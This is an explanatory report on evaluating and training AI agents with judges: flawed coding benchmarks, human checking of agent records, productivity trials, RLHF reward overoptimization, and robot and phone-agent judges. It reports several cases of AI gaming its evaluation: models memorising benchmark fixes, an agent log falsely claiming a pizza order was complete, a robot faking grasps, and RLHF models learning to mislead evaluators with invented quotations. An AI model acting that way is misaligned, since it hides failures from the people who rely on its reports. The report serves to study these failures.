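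A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered almost impossible. One task needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. On tasks like this, a model that remembers the original fix can score higher than one that solves the problem in its own way.

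OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, then a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

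The reviewers looked for four faults, which affect scores in different ways.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | Tests demand a particular way of solving the problem | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out something that the tests require | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests don't check everything that the prompt asks for | Too high |
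| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt that specified a single space where the hidden test required two. An agent that followed the instructions would therefore fail.

The engineers and the agent-assisted review identified the same kind of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, the one fault that makes scores too high. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Nobody established which was right, and neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

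That filter may have missed many low-coverage tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that is too easy produces few failures. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an audit of 100 tasks chosen at random rather than flagged by a filter. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. One task was to let people register with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supplied an email address. The audit is less thorough than OpenAI's, because the author relied on Claude for at least some of the analysis.

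A benchmark with faults that lower scores can still overstate models' ability. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the tasks that OpenAI flagged as broken in its agent-assisted review were impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%. Some models must have passed some of these tasks, perhaps because the tests were too easy, their solutions happened to match the required details, or they had found the answers. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

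Tests that pass some bad changes and fail some good ones can still produce a roughly correct overall score, but they don't reliably show which changes are good.

### Writing down what maintainers want

One remedy is for maintainers to turn their standards into explicit criteria. For the benchmark in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into blockers, which a change must meet, and other criteria that affect only its score. Tests check what the code does, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

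Each task's author checked for criteria that were too lenient by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and for criteria that were too strict by writing a valid solution that differed from the reference. A model can also adapt the tests to harmless differences such as function names, which would avoid the `get_annotation` problem.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the change would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had required correct use of the function for acceptance, so the change failed.

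Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that its first version of the benchmark had 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro. A detailed rubric helps graders apply one maintainer's standards consistently, but METR's 68% suggests that another maintainer might have different standards.

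Maintainers can also accept code that doesn't do what the agent claimed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make open-source software faster. They re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs its tests didn't cover.

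In one case, an agent reported that its change had cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours later, and nobody reported repeating the measurement. The change included a test that failed if the new code took more than 2 seconds, which gave the maintainers some evidence of its speed. But the test didn't time the old code, so it couldn't confirm the size of the improvement. If the agent had exaggerated the improvement, accepting its claim would have been an evidence error.

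Acceptance depended strongly on the agent's history with the project, rising from between 31% and 37% to 70% as its track record improved. The content of the change was a weaker guide to whether it would be accepted. A good record is reasonable evidence when checking a change takes a lot of work, but it is only indirect evidence of that change's quality. Maintainers' decisions were somewhat related to whether the claims were true. Qi and colleagues tested claims from both groups and confirmed 18 of the 30 merged ones, compared with 6 of 23 rejected ones. But they selected and tested the two groups differently, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how well the maintainers judged.

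## People checking an agent's work from its record

The maintainers in METR's study were judging projects they knew well. Someone who asks an agent to look up a price often knows little about the subject and has only a few minutes to decide whether to trust the answer. Trained annotators with detailed guidelines agree closely about an agent's steps, but an ordinary user has neither the training nor the guidelines.

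*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work from its record. Each had 12 participants, who worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for a web-browsing agent. It shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

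### What users miss in a full record

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

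In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant had asked for pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three as added, and the participant believed it, but only two were in the basket. This was an evidence error, because the basket was visible in the browser.

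Participants found the record long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the record only if something seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Reading an agent's full record can take longer than doing the task. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that worked together to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

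### Shorter records

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants could still open the full record. They judged each answer correct or incorrect, or said they had too little information to tell, which counted as the right verdict on some tasks.

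| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some or all of the differences.

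Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one page, and a summary of the plan won't show the mistake. A reasonable-looking process is therefore only a proxy for a correct answer, and models trained on people's approval may learn to make their process look reasonable without getting the answer right.

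### Faster and more confident, but missing as many errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to highlighted passages in the full record. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could browse the web. The counts below were calculated from the published averages.

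| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions added |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
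| Confidence (1–7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the new interface, participants took less time and their accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The gain came from accepting two more correct answers. They still accepted 46% of the wrong answers, the same share as before.

The new interface also made participants' confidence less informative. With the ordinary record, they were less confident in answers they wrongly accepted than in those they rightly accepted, so low confidence was a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the new interface.

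The interface made the criterion more explicit, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that its green ticks may have reassured people. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

### What a sample of 12 can show

Small studies are good at revealing which mistakes people make. If a quarter of users would make a certain mistake, there is a 97% chance ($1-0.75^{12}$) that at least one of 12 participants will make it. Small studies are much worse at measuring how common a mistake is or whether a new design prevents it.

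Treating the verdicts in the third study as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy that runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 21. Stating the requirements could therefore help almost as much as human rubrics did on *RubricBench*. The time saved is also uncertain, because its interval includes zero even for the errors that participants caught. The interval for the increase in confidence when accepting wrong answers only just excludes zero, and this was one of several comparisons.

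The participants' accuracy may not be typical either. Many of them did the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life.

### Deciding what counts while reading

Some participants in the first study changed the task after seeing a result. They added dishes once they had seen the menu, or asked for a different format. One asked for a comparison of several restaurants when the first restaurant's website failed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring to follow these changes.

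The aquarium task shows why users can't always state the criterion in advance. Ticket prices varied by day, which the request didn't mention. The three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. They had no reason to choose a method until they learned that prices varied.

In such cases, a judge can't correctly infer the criterion from the request, because the user hasn't settled it yet. At most, the judge can notice that the user still has to decide.

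Seeing a result can also lower the user's standard. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". The participant may have sensibly judged that the sixth recipe wasn't worth more effort, or may have accepted a result they would have rejected if asked beforehand. A verdict collected afterwards doesn't show which explanation is right.

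### Showing people what an agent thinks they want

Listing an agent's assumptions lets users see how it has understood them. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested a related idea in a game with 279 participants after exclusions. The player walked to one of four stations, and an AI teammate had to infer which one from the player's movements and bring the right tool. Some players always saw which stations the teammate still considered possible, some could check by clicking a button, and some never saw them.

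The three groups didn't differ significantly in steps needed, time taken or satisfaction scores. The evidence that the information improved how people perceived the collaboration comes from their written comments. Among players who never saw it, 36% described being confused by the teammate's behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw it described trying to influence the teammate. ChatGPT-4o sorted the comments into themes, and one of the researchers checked its work.

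The teammate rarely stayed wrong for long, which may be why the information did not improve performance. Each time the player moved away from a station, the teammate multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. It acted once a station's probability exceeded 0.95. If two stations were equally likely, one step away from the second raised the first to $0.5/(0.5+0.025)$, or about 0.952, enough for the teammate to act. A web agent that misunderstands a request may not get such clear evidence of its mistake, so showing its assumptions could matter more.

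### Checking an analysis in a laboratory

A scientist who gives an agent a new analysis usually has no known answer to check the result against. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing whether agents could do such work acceptably. The test tasks had expected values, but the researchers also examined how the agents reached their results.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory calculated an average for each fly, then averaged those across the group. The agent used only one fly, and its result was close enough to the expected value to pass. If three flies move at speeds of 6, 10 and 14, using the middle one gives the correct average of 10, but using either of the others doesn't. Like the pupil who simplified 16/64, the agent reached a right answer by a wrong method. Without an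 expected value, a reviewer would have had to check the method to know whether to trust the result.

Another task was to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs. The legs should alternate as a fly walks, so if they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check is much quicker than reading the whole record, but it requires knowing how flies walk.

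A plot can look plausible and still contain a mistake. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors and the legs in the plot still alternate, but each label is on the wrong frame.

Writing the whole method into the request would give the agent and the judge a more explicit criterion, but the researchers disagreed about how much detail to include. The project's supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test, and success would then no longer show whether the agent could choose a sound method. Other scientists might also give the agent much less detail. These episodes come from one laboratory, so they show what checking can involve but not how often agents make such mistakes.

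### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can also misjudge progress when they do much of the work themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

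Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The developers had some ability to judge time, since their predictions for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). The measured slowdown also came from times they had reported themselves. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the reported times showed 24%.

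The developers misjudged how AI affected the time their tasks took. The criterion was clear, but a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Comparing average times with and without AI would have helped, but each developer had only about 15 tasks, which varied in difficulty. The error came largely from this lack of evidence, which left room for other impressions to influence the estimate.

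One such impression is how easy the work feels. In ordinary work, ease is a reasonable sign of speed because a task that needs less effort usually takes less time. AI can break this link by replacing concentrated work with easier work that takes longer. Suppose a developer could write a function in 60 minutes of hard thinking, but with AI spends 30 minutes thinking and 41 reading and correcting its suggestions. Working with AI may feel faster even though it takes 11 minutes longer.

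Recordings showed that developers working with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, reviewing, waiting or idle. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues therefore list ease only as a possible reason why developers kept using AI. Ease also has value in itself, so a developer might reasonably prefer the slower method because it is easier, but would be wrong to report it as faster.

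### How the slowdown stands now

The measured slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, and later evidence points towards a speed-up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% among the ten developers who had taken part before, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

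METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Those were probably the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers also had trouble recording their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of about 20% after allowing for the missing people and tasks, but its assumptions were chosen to favour a high figure.

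METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone a model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, so success was explicitly defined and a computer could measure it. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model helped more, but the study didn't measure how either compares with working alone.

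In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributes much of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

None of this shows that people have become better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. A researcher can use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but that adds little value if nobody needs it.

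METR knows of no study other than the original trial that compared developers' beliefs with measured times for the same people. The evidence that developers misjudge their speed therefore comes from 16 people using tools that are now well over a year old.

Even a developer who is right about working faster may overestimate the project's progress. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised coding productivity but didn't increase software output as much. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the time saved writing code went into checking it.

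## Agents trained on a judge's approval

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a robot to grasp objects by having people compare short videos of its behaviour. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

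The people made an evidence error because the camera angle hid the gap between the hand and the object. That error might hardly have mattered on a fixed set of attempts. If only one attempt in 100 falsely looks like a grasp, a judge who wrongly passes it but gets the other 99 right is 99% accurate. But if training then teaches the robot to make only false grasps, the same judge will be wrong every time.

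### From comparisons to a reward

The training method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). As the agent acts, the system shows a person pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equally good or declines to compare them.

A reward model then learns to predict these choices. It assigns a reward $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ to each moment, based on what the agent observed and did, and adds up the rewards over a clip. If the totals for two clips are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is

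$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. It works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. If $R_1$ is 1.5 and $R_2$ is 0.5, the predicted chance that the person chooses clip 1 is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to minimise the sum of $-\log \hat P$ over the choices people made. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose clip 1 and 1.31 if they chose clip 2, so a less likely choice adds more to the loss. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance then never exceeds 95%, which limits the influence of any one mistaken choice.

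The agent then learns to maximise the predicted reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. Its behaviour supplies new clips, and the system asks people to compare the pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagree most.

Training on a judge's approval suits tasks where people can recognise success but not easily define it. A simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons of its behaviour, which a person made in less than an hour. A reward that researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

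A comparison between two clips shows only which one looks better, and both may be failures. The reward model also has no fixed score for success, because adding the same amount to the reward at every moment would not change any of its predictions about clips of equal length.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped agents from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. This works when people can see what the reward model got wrong. If the behaviour also fools people, as it did when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object, new comparisons reinforce the reward model's error.

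### Testing video judges for robots

Many developers now use vision-language models to score videos of robots. In *RoboReward* (2026), each model scores a robot's progress out of five from a video of its attempt. The benchmark ranks the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between their scores and the correct ones. A specialised model with 8 billion parameters had an error of 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.811 for GPT-5.

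Another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave full marks to a robot that had collapsed beside a drawer without opening it, but only two out of five to one that had opened the drawer. It also gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. As with the robot hand in 2017, the judge accepted an arrangement of objects that looked like success.

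Mean absolute error doesn't show which way a judge errs. A judge that scores every failure one point too high could have the same error as one that scores every success one point too low, but only the first would reward failed attempts during training. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) therefore reports precision and recall on about 40,000 simulated attempts, and argues that a reward model needs high precision so that the robot doesn't learn from false passes. During training, its system stops an attempt as soon as the judge reports success, so a false pass can also end an attempt before the robot has finished.

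Progress usually rises with time in a successful attempt, so a judge could score it well throughout a video just by estimating how much of the video has passed. Failed attempts reveal this shortcut. *Robometer* (2026) describes an earlier system that simulates failures by rewinding videos, so that progress appears to be lost. *Robometer*'s own model learns both to estimate progress in each frame and to compare whole attempts. In one example, a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped it. The model's progress estimate rose steadily, then fell sharply at the drop, whereas the *RoboReward* model's estimate stayed high. *Robometer* chose this example, so it illustrates what a good progress judge should do but doesn't show how often the model does it.

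*HELP* (2026) points out that *RoboReward*'s benchmark mainly covers short tasks with one rough score at the end, and that existing benchmarks don't adequately cover long tasks with detailed labels along the way. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (October 2026) introduces a benchmark for attempts where something goes wrong and the robot may recover. Developers are also creating more failures for training. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites DenseReward, a method that synthesises them.

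### When more optimisation makes the result worse

A learned reward can differ from what people want either because the reward model mispredicts their choices or because they choose something they don't want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of the first kind of error.

Gao and colleagues needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they replaced people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses from a language model. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then used them as proxies to optimise the language model's responses. They could compare the proxy score with the large model's score at every stage.

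They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's using the *KL divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

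where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of response $y$ before and after optimisation. If a model now always gives a response that it used to give 1% of the time, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the true score $R$ closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gain disappears. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The table uses illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ and assumes the proxy score equals $d$. In the experiments, proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

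| Responses to choose from | Proxy score ($d$) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta=2$, which corresponds to about 150 responses. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while the responses get worse. With reinforcement learning, the true score also rises and then falls, but over a longer distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7, falls to 0.98 when $d$ is 5 and returns to zero when $d$ is about 7.4.

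In one of the experiments, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its true score was 0.48. Among 100 responses, one about a tornado's swirling cloud had the highest proxy score, 0.90, and its true score was −0.34. The trend is much less regular for single questions than for averages, and for this question the true score later recovered.

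Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline by themselves. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy will then have a true score 1 above average, on average, so picking a higher proxy score still helps. For the true score to fall, the proxy has to become systematically misleading. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length where adding more improves them.

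Larger reward models and more training data both delayed the decline. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the true score at any given distance from that point.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 responses and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But they warned that their formulas might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the models they studied could not do. Their results are also now four years old.

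### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers wasn't the only cause.

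Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how much additional comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true quality of possible responses varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, a share $p$ of responses is relevant to any one prompt, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. If optimisation may move the model by a divergence of at most $K$, the average gain $\Delta$ satisfies

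$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different responses. The data contain no information about the quality of any others, so the system can do no better than find the best relevant response among those $2M$.

If $p$ is 1%, this limit is about 2.3$\sigma$ with 600 comparisons and 4.2$\sigma$ with 300,000, so five hundred times as much data less than doubles it. With 600 comparisons, it makes sense to stop once the model has moved by a divergence of about 2.6, because moving it further can't raise the limit but gives it more room to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

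Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again treating a large model's scores as the truth. The best true score rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish steeply. They only chose among existing responses or reweighted them. They didn't train a new language model or use human preferences.

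A small number of known answers can help more than many additional preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve reasoning problems while acting as its own evaluator. Its reward came from its own answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve as evaluator. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

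### People who became worse at spotting wrong answers

Large reward models can't show what happens when the final judges are people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained the model on human approval or a stand-in for it.

In one task, the agent answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, the agent wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts in both tasks.

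For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbots' responses. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

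| Task and reward | False passes before | False passes after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false-pass figures are the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. An easier or harder mix of questions therefore can't explain the increase. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one of the reading conditions, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

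After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited its statistics as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One faulty program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

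In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the reading experiment's code. During training, the language model saw only a short extract of each passage, and about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The original study's first author told them that this was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either.

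Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences as the reward. With something close to the original set-up, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. When they used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave that model and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, while something else, perhaps the newer model, prevented the decline.

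They didn't repeat the human study, the training with the other reading reward or the programming experiment. They found a less severe version of the same flaw in the programming experiment, where training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The false-pass figures still describe what happened when people judged those models, but they are poor evidence about training in which the model and its judge have the information they need. They show what happens when a judge rewards claims it can't check. The judge lacked the passage, much as judges of the robot hand's videos lacked depth, and in both cases the results improved when the judge received the missing evidence.

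### Thirty judges for phone agents

An agent trained on a judge's approval can learn to repeat behaviour that the judge wrongly approved, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary attempts may not predict how useful it is for training. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* is one of the few studies to test both accuracy and usefulness for training. It paired each of six methods for judging an agent's use of a phone with each of five models, and scored the resulting 30 judges on 931 attempts that people had labelled.

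| What the judge used | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.6V | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 48 screenshots | 90.9% | 90.8% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| All screenshots, with actions marked | 89.8% | 90.6% | 84.7% | 82.2% | 80.1% |
| Last screen and a summary of the steps | 89.3% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 86.1% | 84.9% |
| Mainly a text log of actions and screens | 87.7% | 88.2% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
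| Screenshots and a list of sub-goals | 83.7% | 78.1% | 81.3% | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| Last screen only | 83.8% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 81.5% |

The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Judges that saw only the last screen were among the worst, probably because an agent can finish a task and then open another screen. Judges that used sub-goals saw more but did little better. A model wrote these sub-goals from the instruction. GPT-5 mini passed only 64% of successful attempts when it used them, compared with 95% when it just looked at the screenshots. Like the guessed rubrics for written answers, the sub-goals may have included requirements that the task didn't have.

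The models also tended to err in different directions. On the attempts that at least four of the five adapted methods misjudged, Qwen gave 71 false passes and 7 false fails, while GPT-5 mini gave 18 false passes and 30 false fails. Qwen often overlooked a condition, such as the requirement that a car park be the nearest one, or passed a task that was only partly complete.

The study then trained the same small agent four times, changing only the source of the reward. One run used the rule-based check built into AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The other three used the judge that looks at up to 48 screenshots, with a different model as the judge each time.

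| Source of reward | Agreement with human labels | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | Final success rate, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate judges generally produced better agents. The rule-based check had an advantage because the study also used it to measure the agents' success. An agent trained on the check could learn any quirks in it and gain credit for them in the final test.

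### Why precision can matter more than accuracy

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%. So about one in 16 of the attempts that GPT-5.2 judged successful had failed, compared with one in five for Qwen.

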